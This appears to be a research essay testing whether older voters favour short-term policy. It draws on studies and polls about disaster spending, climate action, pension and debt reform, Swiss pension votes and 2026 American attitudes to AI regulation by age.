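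*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American disaster spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage, and conclude that voters give politicians a reason to spend too little on preparedness.

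Their data show how counties voted, not what individual voters knew or wanted. Relief payments follow a crisis that everyone has noticed, often with a presidential visit, while few people know what their government spent on flood defences. The same results could therefore come from voters who dislike waiting, who doubt that preparation works, or who have never heard of it. Only the first explanation would support the age argument, and publicity might be enough to win over the third group.

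The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises later research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which found no preference among voters for relief over preparedness, although legislators typically assume there is one. This need not contradict Healy and Malhotra, because people can value preparedness when a researcher mentions it and still not think about it when they vote. Politicians who expect no electoral reward for preparedness may therefore be right, even if they misjudge what voters want.

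An ageing electorate could make policy more short-sighted even if older voters are no less patient than younger ones. This would happen if politicians accepted the popular view that pensioners do not care about the future and acted on it.

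## Age and support for climate action

The age argument should apply best to climate policy, because most of the costs come now and most of the benefits come decades later. In most surveys, older people support climate action less than younger people do, but in Europe the gap is small. The European Commission's *Climate change* (2025) surveyed 26,319 people across all 27 EU member states in February and March 2025. It found that 86% of people under 25 and 79% of those aged 55 and over supported the EU's goal of net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050.

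| Share who say that... | 15–24 | 25–39 | 40–54 | 55+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| human activity causes climate change | 89% | 86% | 84% | 83% |
| climate change is a serious problem | 88% | 86% | 83% | 84% |
| they support the 2050 goal | 86% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| it is important that their government expands renewable energy | 92% | 90% | 89% | 88% |
| importing less fossil fuel would benefit the EU | 78% | 77% | 75% | 71% |

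Most of the decline in support for the 2050 goal happens before the age of 55, and concern about climate change does not fall after that. If self-interest drove these attitudes, the decline would come mostly after 55, because a 45-year-old will probably live to see 2050 and a 75-year-old almost certainly won't. However, the oldest group includes everyone aged 55 and over, so it could hide a steeper fall among the very old.

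Older people's lower support for the goal also partly reflects indecision. Opposition is 15% among both people aged 40 to 54 and those over 55. Support is two points lower among the over-55s, and the share who don't know is two points higher. On fossil fuel imports, the over-55s are slightly less likely than people aged 40 to 54 to disagree, but twice as likely to have no opinion.

Support for the 2050 goal is about four percentage points lower among people over 55 than among younger people, so a ten-point increase in the older group's share of the population would lower overall support by only about 0.4 points.

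The gap is wider in the United States, where Gallup found in 2018 that 70% of adults under 35 worried about global warming, compared with 56% of those over 55, still a majority. In Germany, people over 43 rated the threat from the climate crisis at just under 6 out of 10 on average, and about one in four rated it at least 8, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Concerns about climate widespread among middle-aged and older people in Germany*.

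### Willingness to pay

Survey participants can endorse a distant target without paying anything, so asking whether they would pay more is a stricter test of support. *The Generational Divide in Support for Environmental Policies* uses a 1999 survey of more than 14,000 Europeans, in which willingness to pay more for petrol to protect the environment fell steadily with age. The decline remained after the researchers controlled for people's social and economic circumstances, knowledge of environmental risks and worry about climate change, so differences in worry alone do not explain it.

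*Climate Change, Population Ageing and Public Spending* (Andor, Schmidt and Sommer, 2018) analysed answers from more than 12,000 households in Germany. It used statistical models designed for ranked answers, such as degrees of concern, including one that allows age to matter more at one end of the scale than at the other. Older people were less concerned about climate change and less likely to support subsidies for renewable energy. They also wanted less public money spent on environmental policies and were willing to pay less for them personally.

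However, older people in the same study were more concerned about other global challenges. This suggests that they rank the world's problems differently rather than caring less about all of them. The 2025 European survey shows a mild version of this pattern. People over 55 were more likely than those under 25 to name armed conflict among the world's most serious problems (63% against 59%) and less likely to name climate change (46% against 51%).

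The German evidence on payment is also inconsistent. Andor, Frondel and Sommer (2018) found that older Germans were more likely to say they would pay for renewable electricity. Different survey questions may explain some of the inconsistency, since agreeing to pay something for green power is not the same as naming a large sum for environmental policy. But if the direction of the age gap depends on the question, the gap is a poor basis for claims about how older voters weigh the future.

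### Growing older or being born earlier

In *Popular support for environmental protection* (2021), Geys, Heggedal and Sørensen tried to separate the effect of ageing from that of birth cohort. They used Norwegian election surveys from 1989 to 2013, in which some of the same people answered at successive elections, four years apart. Suppose a person's concern for the environment is the sum of an age effect f, a cohort effect and a period effect g. Between the ages of a and a + 4, and the years t and t + 4, that person's concern changes by

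f(a + 4) − f(a) + g(t + 4) − g(t)

The cohort effect drops out because nobody's year of birth changes. Assuming that the events of a four-year period affect 70-year-olds and 40-year-olds equally, the period effect is the same for both groups, so if only the 70-year-olds lose concern, the difference must come from age.

Geys and colleagues found that climate concern rises in early adulthood and falls later. BI Norwegian Business School's *Growing older makes you care less about climate protection* (2020) summarises the research and also mentions German data. It puts the turning point at about 45 and gives a predicted drop of 11% between the ages of 60 and 72.

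The age at which concern starts to decline is less certain than the shape of the curve, because if concern was rising steadily among people of all ages, the decline could appear to start later than it does. The surveys also covered environmental protection in general, and they ended five years before Greta Thunberg began her school strike.

This still supports the age argument better than anything in the research on money does. It suggests that ageing itself makes people somewhat less willing to prioritise the environment, although it does not show why. The cause could be a shorter time horizon, more pressing worries about health, or a general drift towards conservative views.

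Across forty elections in eleven Western countries, each generation was more likely to vote Green than the one before it, but people became less likely to do so as they aged. Future pensioners may therefore be more likely to vote Green than today's, though less likely than they were when young.

### Whether looking ahead closes the gap

If older people care less about the climate because they focus on the near future, the age gap should be smaller among people who habitually look further ahead. Researchers tested this first with data from 44,387 Europeans. Older people generally gave climate change less thought, but this gap was smaller in countries whose cultures put more weight on the long term. A country's average education, income per head and population density had no such effect.

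In a second study, of 798 Americans, older people had weaker intentions to act on climate change. The age gap was smaller among those who said they considered the future consequences of their actions, and larger among those who focused on immediate ones.

These results link the age gap to how people think about time, but they fit the mortality explanation badly, because a 75-year-old who thinks carefully about the future is about as likely to live to 2050 as one who does not. Neither study measured support for policies. The American study also excluded people who denied climate change, who were disproportionately Republican, so it left out some of the political disagreement that might be an alternative explanation to age.

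### What happens when people become parents

Researchers cannot lengthen people's lives to see whether their politics change. The closest available substitute is Gazmararian's study of new parents in *Valuing the Future*. It compares the change in new parents' views with the change among similar people who did not have a child. This removes the effects of fixed differences between the two groups and of shifts in national opinion that affect both equally. The comparison assumes that, without the births, both groups' views would have changed by the same amount.

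Gazmararian checked this by looking for a change in attitudes before the child arrived, and found none. But he could easily have missed a modest trend, because the estimated change was −2 percentage points with a standard error of 3 (*Valuing the Future*, appendix).

The 4.3-point rise in support among the 187 new parents is equivalent to about eight of them changing their minds. The measure of support includes everyone who wanted at least "some action" on climate change, so the rise is not specifically a rise in demand for immediate action. By 2014, 68% of the original participants had dropped out of the survey, although Gazmararian argues that their views on climate change probably had little to do with their leaving.

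In one version of the analysis, the effect was 4 points in the first two years after the child arrived and 2 points in the next two, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that it faded. If parents support climate policy because they now care about a longer future, it is unclear why the effect would fade so soon, since a three-year-old has almost as much future ahead as a newborn. A temporary effect would fit a different explanation, in which a new baby briefly makes the future more vivid.

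Two experiments tested this more directly. In 2023, Gazmararian asked half of a sample of 2,006 American adults to think about their children, or to imagine having some. Everyone then said how willing they were to give something up now for the next generation, and to pay higher taxes to fight climate change for that generation's benefit. The prompt raised willingness to give something up by 0.17 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen person who saw the prompt would score higher than one who did not about 55 times in 100. The prompt also raised willingness to pay the higher taxes.

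The two questions are so similar that anything that changes one answer will probably change the other. The second experiment, in 2024, avoided this problem. Gazmararian asked some of 1,269 parents to write about their hopes for their children, then asked everyone unrelated questions, and finally asked about the future and about climate policy without mentioning future generations. The writing task raised willingness to make sacrifices for the future by 0.11 standard deviations. It also raised support for climate policy, though apparently by less than in the first experiment.

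Gazmararian estimates that part of the effect on climate views came from longer time horizons. The estimate assumes that, once he controlled for traits such as age, income and trust, nothing else influenced both people's horizons and their climate views. He calls this assumption strong and untestable. The second experiment's result is more sensitive to violations of it than the first's.

The experiments show that reminding people of their children can make them a little more willing to pay for climate policy. They do not show that old age makes people less willing, because having fewer years left to live is not the opposite of having a child, and many older people have children and grandchildren to think about. Ageing could still affect climate politics through parenthood. Populations age partly because people have fewer children, so an ageing country may have fewer new parents, even if its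 pensioners are as far-sighted as anyone else.

### Older populations and national climate policy

Another part of the age argument, beyond public opinion, is that governments in older countries will do less about climate change. Researchers tested this by comparing the share of each country's population over 65 with its climate pledges as of November 2021, around the time of the Glasgow climate conference. They controlled for national income, losses from extreme weather and public spending on health. In this simple comparison, older countries' pledges were not significantly weaker.

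The researchers suspected that other differences between countries were hiding the effect, so they used instrumental variables, a method that uses only the variation in ageing that outside factors predict. These factors were the share of women in the population, the death rate from cardiovascular disease and the smoking rate.

With this method, each extra percentage point in the share of people over 65 was associated with 1.9% higher pledged emissions per head in 2030, counting pledges that depend on foreign aid, and with 0.7 fewer climate laws. It was also associated with 0.28°C more warming on a measure that estimates how much the world would warm if every country were as ambitious as the one being assessed.

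The last figure is too large to believe. National pledges on that scale range from 1.2°C to 5.1°C, so a 14-percentage-point difference in the share of older people would move a country from the most ambitious pledge in the world to the least.

The method works only if the outside factors affect climate policy solely through ageing, and there is good reason to doubt this. Women in the EU are more likely than men to call climate change a serious problem (87% against 83%), so the share of women could affect policy directly. Latvia, Ukraine and Russia have unusually high shares of women because many men there die early, and these countries differ from Western Europe in much more than age. The factors passed the usual statistical tests, but such tests can miss a flaw that all the factors share.

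### Heat and older voters

Older people can change their views on the climate, and they seem to respond more strongly to hot weather than young people do. In *Global warming cools voters down*, Cotofan, Kuralbayeva and Matakos (2024) compared regions of OECD countries as temperatures varied. When temperatures were higher, people were more concerned about climate change, more supportive of environmental agendas and less supportive of extreme and populist parties. Older people accounted for most of these changes. The effects lasted up to three years, according to King's College London's *Climate change could have significant impact on voter behaviour* (2024).

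One likely reason is that heat is more dangerous to older people, so climate change is already a near-term risk for an 80-year-old in a hot flat. The European Commission cites an estimate of 47,690 heat-related deaths in Europe in 2023.

Short time horizons could explain why older people become concerned once the harm is immediate, but would give them little reason to back a wider environmental agenda. Cutting emissions does almost nothing to cool the next few summers, so someone who thought only of their own remaining years would want air conditioning and better hospitals instead. Older people may also react more strongly just because they start out less concerned, which leaves more room for their concern to grow.

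Heat also made older people more worried about what climate policies would cost, and they favoured measures to soften the economic impact. Younger people were less worried about the cost and more willing to pay higher energy bills. Older voters could therefore be both more concerned about the climate and more resistant to a carbon tax that did not compensate them.

Hotter summers alone are unlikely to close the age gap. Other researchers have found that a hot spell raises concern in the short run, but repeated exposure gradually erodes it. Heat and drought also affect environmental concern and Green voting less in the Mediterranean than in cooler parts of Europe.

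### Party and education

Concern about climate change varies much more by political affiliation than by age. Bruegel's *Europeans still want climate action, but don't trust governments to deliver* (2025) draws on an April 2024 survey of 7,819 people in France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden. In Germany, 87% of Green supporters were concerned about climate change, compared with 36% of supporters of the far-right AfD. This gap is 51 percentage points, whereas the youngest and oldest Europeans differ by only four points on whether climate change is a serious problem. The questions are not identical, but this could hardly explain so large a difference.

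Party support predicts support for climate action better than it explains it, since many people support the Greens because they worry about the climate. In Gazmararian's panel, which followed the same Americans over time, support for climate action rose by only about two percentage points when people came to identify as Democrats, no more than when they became parents. *Public Support for Environmental Regulation* (2025) concludes that ideology matters more than knowledge of a policy's details, but the ideology in question is chiefly a preference for environmental policy, so this explanation is close to circular.

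Education has less of this problem, since most people finish it long before anyone surveys them. In the European Commission's survey, 86% of people who stayed in education until at least 20 supported the 2050 goal, compared with 74% of those who left by 15. This 12-point gap is larger than the seven-point gap between the youngest and oldest. Older Europeans are more likely to have left school early, so some of the apparent effect of age may be an effect of schooling. That part would be a cohort difference, which would shrink as better-educated generations grow old.

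### Why older people are less supportive

Discounting probably explains little of the age gap in support. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) uses survey data to estimate how much people of different ages should care about the damage from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Time preference is the same from age 15 to 65 and rises only after that. But in the European Commission's survey, most of the decline in support for the 2050 goal comes before age 55.

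The estimated damage is nevertheless higher for younger people, because a second parameter rises steadily with age. It measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If future generations are richer than we are, a high parameter means that their losses count for less. This could in principle make support decline gradually with age, but the damage estimates are inferred from people's answers and do not measure their views on climate policy. Across countries, the estimates have a weak negative correlation with the share of people willing to give 1% of their income to cut emissions.

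The most plausible explanation is that ageing modestly lowers support for climate action in later life, perhaps partly because older people have a shorter time horizon, and that differences in schooling and upbringing widen the gap between today's young and old. Exposure to heat cannot explain older people's lower support, because heat endangers them most, but its effect on their views shows that those views can change. Politics explains far more of the disagreement among voters than age does, even after allowing for people who choose a party because of its climate policy.

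Opinion can also shift much faster than populations age. Bruegel reports that in 2020 just under two-thirds of Germans and Poles wanted to do everything possible to stop climate change, but in 2024 only about half did. Ageing can explain hardly any of that fall, since only four years had passed. CESSDA, a consortium of European social science archives, also reports that Europeans as a whole have become less willing to pay higher prices or taxes to limit climate change.

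## Age and support for pension and debt reform

Pensions are a sharper test of the age argument than climate policy because it is fairly clear who pays and who gains, and much of the money changes hands within a few years. On climate policy, the gap between young and old in Europe is small, and the benefits are spread across the world. Most European state pensions are pay-as-you-go, meaning today's workers pay for today's pensioners. When the number of pensioners per worker rises, a government can raise the pension age, lower pensions or raise workers' contributions.

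Suppose there are two workers for every pensioner, and everyone works from 25 to 65 and dies at 85. If each worker pays an extra 100 a year, each pensioner receives an extra 200. A 55-year-old would pay 1,000 before retiring and get 4,000 back, but the payments come first, so an impatient person might still refuse. With an annual discount rate r, and v = 1/(1 + r), the 55-year-old gains if

2v^10(1 − v^20) > 1 − v^10

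This holds when r is below about 10.6%. A 25-year-old would pay 4,000 and get 4,000 back, so would lose at any positive discount rate. A 75-year-old would pay nothing and gain immediately.

The table extends this example to the other two reforms, assuming that the government uses the savings to keep contributions down. "Patient" means a discount rate close to zero, and "impatient" means one well above 10.6%.

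| Reform | Selfish person | Age 25 | Age 55 | Age 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pension age | Patient | Roughly neutral | Against | Unaffected |
| Higher pension age | Impatient | For | For | Unaffected |
| Lower pensions | Patient | Roughly neutral | Against | Against |
| Lower pensions | Impatient | For | For | Against |
| Higher contributions | Patient | Roughly neutral | For | For |
| Higher contributions | Impatient | Against | Against | For |

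Patience makes no difference to whether a 75-year-old pensioner opposes lower pensions, because the cut would cost them money immediately. The views of people in their fifties are more informative about patience, since impatience should make them oppose higher contributions and be more willing to accept cuts to their own future pensions.

### Opinions on the three reforms

YouGov's *The majority in all countries also say that their national state pension* covers Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and the United States. In all seven countries, more people opposed than supported raising the pension age, cutting pensions and raising taxes on people of working age. Retired people were more likely than others to oppose cutting pensions, while people who had not retired were more likely to oppose raising the pension age and taxes on workers. This pattern fits self-interest. But the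 non-retired group includes both 25-year-olds and 55-year-olds, so the comparison cannot show whether impatience matters too.

Retired people may also oppose pension cuts because they think the government can afford the current system. In Britain, 62% of retired people considered the state pension affordable, compared with 27% of everyone else.

Diermeier and Schüler's *An empirical study of popular aversion to reforms* reports a 2023 experiment in Germany that asked people to weigh the three reforms against each other. People objected least to higher contributions and rated lower pensions the most painful. They found retiring one year later as unacceptable as paying an extra three percentage points of salary in contributions, which adds up to 1.2 years' pay over a 40-year career. People who heavily discounted the future would much prefer the extra year of work, because it comes at the end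 of their career. The result therefore gives little sign of strong impatience, although some people may simply dread working at 67.

Workers' resistance to a higher pension age can weaken when they are prompted to think about population ageing. In *Pension reform preferences in Germany*, Schuetz, Uebelmesser and colleagues (2023) interviewed 1,000 people of working age by telephone. One group estimated how the ratio of old people to working-age people would change by 2050, a second group made the estimate and was also told the official forecast, and a control group did neither. Making the estimate left people somewhat more likely to say that the pension system needed reform, and more likely to choose a higher pension age over lower pensions. Hearing the forecast as well made little further difference. The study did not include pensioners, so its findings apply only to people of working age.

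Not every study finds the age pattern that self-interest predicts. *Eliciting Individual Preferences for Pension Reform* estimated what people want from their choices between pension schemes, and found differences by age that contradicted that prediction. People's values were an important influence on their choices.

### The Swiss pension votes

Swiss voters decide many pension questions themselves, so their choices have direct consequences that survey answers lack. On 3 March 2024 they voted on two proposals. One would add a thirteenth monthly payment to the state pension each year, without specifying who would pay for it. The other would raise the pension age. gfs.bern's *Analisi VOX Marzo 2024* (2024) surveyed 3,277 eligible voters afterwards.

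| Age | Turnout | Voted for the extra pension |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 43% | 47% |
| 30–39 | 43% | 46% |
| 40–49 | 53% | 56% |
| 50–59 | 61% | 58% |
| 60–69 | 69% | 75% |
| 70 and over | 75% | 59% |

The extra pension passed with 58.2% of the vote. Support was highest among people in their sixties, who had the most to gain because most had nearly finished paying contributions and had their whole retirement ahead. People in their fifties also voted for it, which patient self-interest predicts but strong impatience does not. However, the proposal did not specify how the pension would be funded, so some of them may have expected someone else to pay.

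Self-interest leaves much of the vote unexplained. Among voters aged 70 and over, 41% turned down extra money for themselves, and almost half of those under 40 supported a payment they would not receive for decades. Only 11% of Yes voters mentioned their own benefit as a reason, compared with 25% who mentioned inflation, though people may be reluctant to admit to selfish motives. Support varied more by party than by age. The extra pension was backed by 89% of Social Democrat supporters and 28% of supporters of the pro-business FDP, a gap of 61 points, while the largest gap between age groups was 29 points.

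Yes would have won even without older people's high turnout. If all six age groups had cast the same number of votes, about 57% of the votes would have been Yes. Voters under 60 also appear to have favoured Yes, by about 53% to 47%, although a lead this small could be due to sampling error.

Only about a quarter of voters supported the higher pension age, and a majority of every age group rejected it. Pensioners had no selfish reason to reject it, because they would not have had to work any longer. For young people, the extra years of work were decades away, so impatience should have made them less hostile. Opponents more often argued that people over 60 already struggle to find jobs, and that 65 is late enough to stop working.

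The Swiss still had to decide how to pay for the extra pension. Swissinfo's *VAT to be increased to fund 13th Swiss pension payment* puts its cost at 4.2 billion francs in the first year, rising to 5.4 billion by 2040. Parliament proposed raising value-added tax by 0.4 percentage points (Romy 2026, *The Swiss voted for a pension hike*). Voters and cantons both rejected the increase on 29 November 2026, according to Moneycab's *AHV-Zusatzfinanzierung wird von Volk und Ständen verworfen* (2026), and the government now needs another plan. The first payment was due in December. Even with the tax rise, the first two payments, worth 9 billion francs, would have had no new funding, because the revenue would not have arrived until 2028 (Swissinfo, *Swiss House backs VAT hike; rejects mixed financing for 13th pension*).

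Swiss voters have therefore accepted a benefit and refused two ways of paying for it. This apparent short-termism is hard to blame on the old, because every age group rejected the higher pension age, and pensioners and workers both pay value-added tax, so both had a selfish reason to vote No in November. Some voters may also have objected to this particular tax. The left had wanted to split the cost between value-added tax and payroll contributions, and accused the right of blocking this to force a higher pension age later.

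### Public debt

Government borrowing can pass costs on to people too young to vote. In several economic models, older voters favour debt because they expect to die before it must be repaid. Researchers tested this with the Eurobarometer, a regular survey of EU countries, which asked people whether they agreed that reducing their country's deficit and debt was "not a priority for now". Their main analysis used 112,689 answers from 2014 to 2019.

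Concern about debt rose with age until about 53 and then declined slightly. People of 80 were about two percentage points more likely than people of 53 to say that debt was not a priority, while the difference between the far left and the far right of the political scale was about five points. On these figures, if a tenth of the electorate were 80 instead of 53, the share of voters unconcerned about debt would be about 0.2 points higher.

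The researchers expected young people to be less concerned too, because they have less secure jobs, rely more on public spending and expect to earn more later. Richter and Mata found that middle-aged people are the most patient with money, which could also explain the age pattern. But patience did not predict Americans' views on debt in the survey by Bechtel and colleagues, or in their follow-up with different answer scales.

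The pattern across countries also suggests that older people are protecting their pensions. In countries with high spending per pensioner, people of 80 were about four points less concerned about debt than people of 40, while in countries with low spending, age made no clear difference. If growing old made people impatient about public finances, concern should have declined with age in both groups. This comparison is only suggestive, because countries with generous pensions are also richer and less likely to have been communist. In a significant number of countries, the middle-aged were instead the least concerned. The survey also covered too few years to separate the effects of age from those of birth cohort.

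Making people more aware of government debt does not necessarily make them want to reduce it. Bordignon, Gatti and Turati (2026), in *Are citizens willing to reduce public debt?*, gave a randomly chosen group of Italians information about the debt. The group became more sensitive to the risks of debt but did not consider debt reduction more urgent.

### Support for future generations in general

People's attitudes to pensions and debt reflect both their concern for future generations and their own finances. *Who cares for the future?* (2023) tried to exclude personal finances by asking Germans a question that mentioned no particular policy: how much weight should the government give to future generations, and how much to the pressing problems of people alive today? On a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 put the most weight on future generations, the average answer was 3.86.

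Older people put slightly less weight on future generations. Answers fell by about 0.09 standard deviations, or 0.2 points on the scale, for each standard deviation of age. If a standard deviation of age is about 18 years, 25-year-olds and 75-year-olds would differ by roughly 0.6 points, about as much as people with and without a university degree.

This is some of the most direct evidence that older people give future generations less weight, but it does not show that impatience is the reason. Respondents' willingness to give up something today for a larger gain later did not significantly predict their answers. Young people may also have counted themselves among the "future generations", in which case self-interest would increase the weight they gave those generations. The survey took place in autumn 2020, during a pandemic that was most dangerous to old people. Respondents were asked to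 think about the time after it, but this may not have removed its influence. A single survey also cannot distinguish an age effect from a cohort effect.

### Whether ageing electorates block reform

Older countries tend to spend more on pensions, but this could happen even if pensioners had no political influence. As a share of national income, pension spending equals

(pensioners per worker) × (average pension ÷ output per worker)

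If there are 30 pensioners for every 100 workers and the average pension is 30% of output per worker, pension spending is 9% of national income. If the number of pensioners rises to 40, spending reaches 12% without anyone voting for higher pensions. Keeping it at 9% would require cutting the average pension by a quarter relative to output per worker. Greece and Italy spend about 16% of national income on public pensions, the highest shares mentioned in *Do Europeans believe their pensions will still exist when they retire?* (Trindade Pereira, 2026). Because ageing alone can raise spending, these shares are weak evidence that older voters are getting the policies they want.

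A better test is whether each pensioner gets more as the population ages. A study of 18 rich democracies from 1980 to 2002 found that ageing raised total pension spending but did not make pensions more generous. Other research found that the overall political divide between age groups in Europe did not widen over thirty years of population ageing.

Governments in ageing countries have also passed painful reforms. About two decades ago, Germany decided to raise its pension age from 65 to 67 gradually by around 2030. A study of 21 advanced countries by Fornero and Lo Prete, cited by Schuetz and colleagues, found no significant link between passing a major pension reform and losing the next election. But governments may attempt such reforms only when they feel secure, which would make the reforms look politically safer than they are.

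Phasing in a reform slowly spares pensioners and people close to retirement, who would otherwise have the strongest reasons to object. It also delays the cost for everyone else, so impatient workers should mind less. Discounting can therefore make a long-term reform easier to pass, although it appears in the age argument only as an obstacle.

The disadvantage is that later governments have many years to weaken the reform. Before Germany had finished raising its pension age, it let people with 45 years of work retire at 63, an age that is now rising to 65. It also promised to keep pensions at or above 48% of average earnings until 2025. In December 2025 parliament extended that promise to 2031, over objections from young Christian Democrats in the governing coalition. Schüler (2026) describes further reform as urgent but elusive.

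Governments can also compensate people who would lose from a reform. Häusermann, Kurer and Traber (2019), in *The Politics of Trade-Offs*, tested such compensation in a conjoint experiment on pension packages with 1,873 Swiss citizens. Raising the pension age to 67 for everyone reduced support for a package, as did lowering pensions. Raising women's pension age from 64 to 65, to match men's, increased support. Giving more part-time and low-paid workers access to occupational pensions raised support by almost five percentage points, enough to offset the support lost through some cuts.

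Many packages that would have cut pension spending by 2.3% to 6.3% won majority support in the experiment. Packages with the deepest cuts and little or no compensation almost never did. These results held even among people who did not think reform was pressing.

Reforms have done less well in real votes than in the experiment. In 2017 Swiss voters narrowly rejected the reform on which the experiment was based, after parliament had changed some of its terms. In 2022 they approved the increase in women's pension age, with just under 51% of the vote, and a rise in value-added tax. They then rejected a higher pension age in 2024 and a tax rise in 2026, so the details of a reform and its timing matter.

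France shows that younger people can block reform too. In October 2025 the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, pledged to suspend the increase in the pension age from 62 to 64 until the 2027 presidential election, according to the University of Granada's *European nations have no choice but to raise retirement ages* (2025). YouGov also reports that the government had to postpone the increase, but its survey found that people who had not yet retired were more likely than retirees to oppose a higher pension age. France's retreat is therefore poor evidence that pensioners hold back reform.

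Many voters who accept the need for reform doubt that governments can carry it out. Allianz's *Pension Reform Survey 2026* covered more than 8,000 people in eight countries, and in most of the countries over 80% said reform was necessary. Only 42% of Germans and 36% of Italians were confident their government could deliver it. Allianz sells private pensions and so has an interest in such findings, but they fit Jacobs and Matthews' view that distrust makes people reluctant to pay now for benefits later.

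## Age, time horizons and public views of AI risk

American polls from 2026 do not show that older people are less interested than younger people in regulating AI. They should be less interested if short horizons make them less willing to support climate action. In a Fox News (2026) survey of 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May, 84% of those aged 65 and over called federal action on AI regulation urgent, compared with 69% of those under 30. In the older group, 88% said regulation should prioritise protecting the public interest over promoting innovation, compared with 66% of the younger group.

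The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an even wider gap among 1,007 likely voters surveyed on 10–11 June. Of those aged 65 and over, 73% were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth, compared with 41% of those aged 18 to 34. Young voters were also less keen on specific safeguards. Half preferred compulsory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems had the support of 74% of young voters and 86% of all voters.

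But the size of the gap depends heavily on the poll. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) asked 3,488 adults a very similar question later that month and found that 59% of the oldest group and 55% of the youngest were more concerned than excited. The AI Policy Institute used opt-in online panels, while Pew recruits its panel at random, so Pew's figure is probably more accurate for adults in general. The two polls also sampled different populations, and Pew asked about AI "in daily life". Fox News drew its sample at random from a voter file, so opt-in panels cannot explain the gap it found.

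Polls that ask whether the government has done enough about AI find almost no age gap. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults on 19–23 March. It found that 78% of those born from 1997 to 2008 and 74% of those born from 1946 to 1964 answered "not enough". The share was only 55% among people born before 1946, but 36% of them gave no opinion. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found majorities for more regulation in every generation.

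### Fearing AI and wanting to regulate it

Young adults are often the most pessimistic about what AI will do. In a February Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 48% of those under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*). Part of the gap arises because more of the older group were unsure (21%, compared with 8% of those under 30). Among those who gave an opinion, the gap narrows from 13 points to about 8.

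This need not conflict with the Fox News result, because expecting harm and wanting regulation are different attitudes. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July and asked them about both. Younger adults were much more likely than older ones to expect AI to harm the country over the next ten years, but the age groups hardly differed on whether the government had done too little to regulate it.

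| Poll, 2026 | Answer | Youngest group | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, May | Regulation is urgent | 69% | 84% |
| YouGov, May | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 79% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | AI will harm society within 20 years | 48% | 35% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | AI will harm the US within 10 years | 47% | 30% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Too little regulation | 74% | 70% |

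All these polls compare people under 30 with people aged 65 and over. In the Annenberg survey, these groups are small enough that chance could plausibly explain a gap smaller than about 10 or 11 points. It could therefore explain the four-point gap on regulation, but it is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap in pessimism.

An older person who doesn't know what AI will do can reasonably want safety rules, and a young person can expect harm without believing that Congress will prevent it. The polls don't show how common either view is. They also give conflicting results on which age group is more pessimistic. In the YouGov poll, a third of adults under 30 were optimistic about AI's long-term effects, the highest share of any age group, although pessimists outnumbered optimists at every age. In Pew's February survey, only 14% of young adults expected a positive effect on society, a slightly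 lower share than in any other group. Pew let people answer that the good and bad would balance out, which may explain some of the difference.

### Explanations for the age pattern

Young people's greater use of AI does not explain their pessimism. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. If attitudes depended only on use, under-30s would have been slightly less likely than over-65s to expect harm (about 38% compared with 42%), but they were more likely to expect it (47% compared with 30%). Use also explains hardly any of the difference in support for regulation, since non-users and light users gave almost the same answers.

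Jobs are a better explanation for the pessimism. Pew found that the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of those aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI, though Axios notes that research suggests the real share is smaller.

Yet young people do not consistently expect more job losses than older people do. They did in the Quinnipiac poll (81%, compared with 66% of baby boomers), but Pew found them and people aged 30 to 64 equally likely to expect losses, and CBS News (2026) found them somewhat less likely to. The Annenberg survey from February and March asked about people's own jobs, and those aged 30 to 49 were the most worried, at 44%, compared with 29% of the under-30s and 8% of the over-65s. Most of the over-65s did not have a job, but about 30% of those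 who did were worried, much the same as among young workers.

Retirement could therefore make older people less gloomy about AI, but it gives them no reason to find regulation more urgent. If they cared only about their own jobs and incomes, they should find regulation less urgent.

Distrust of companies has grown fastest among the young. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of the youngest generation said the people leading AI development did not represent their interests, compared with 43% of baby boomers. This distrust fits young people's pessimism, but like their worries about jobs, it is a reason to expect them to be the keenest on regulation.

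General caution about new technology fits older people's answers better. It would explain why they want the public protected and development slowed even though they are not especially sure that AI will do harm. *Support for AI Development* (2024) found that Americans who were more willing to take risks were also more supportive of developing AI, but this link between individuals' attitudes does not show that caution causes the age gap. Familiarity may also matter, since only 20% of people over 65 had heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 66% of those under 30.

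The age gap has also changed too fast for time horizons to be its main cause. Pew has asked whether people are more concerned than excited about AI since 2021:

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

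The gap between the youngest and oldest groups fell from 20 points in 2024 to four in 2026. Changes in life expectancy over those two years were too small to explain the drop.

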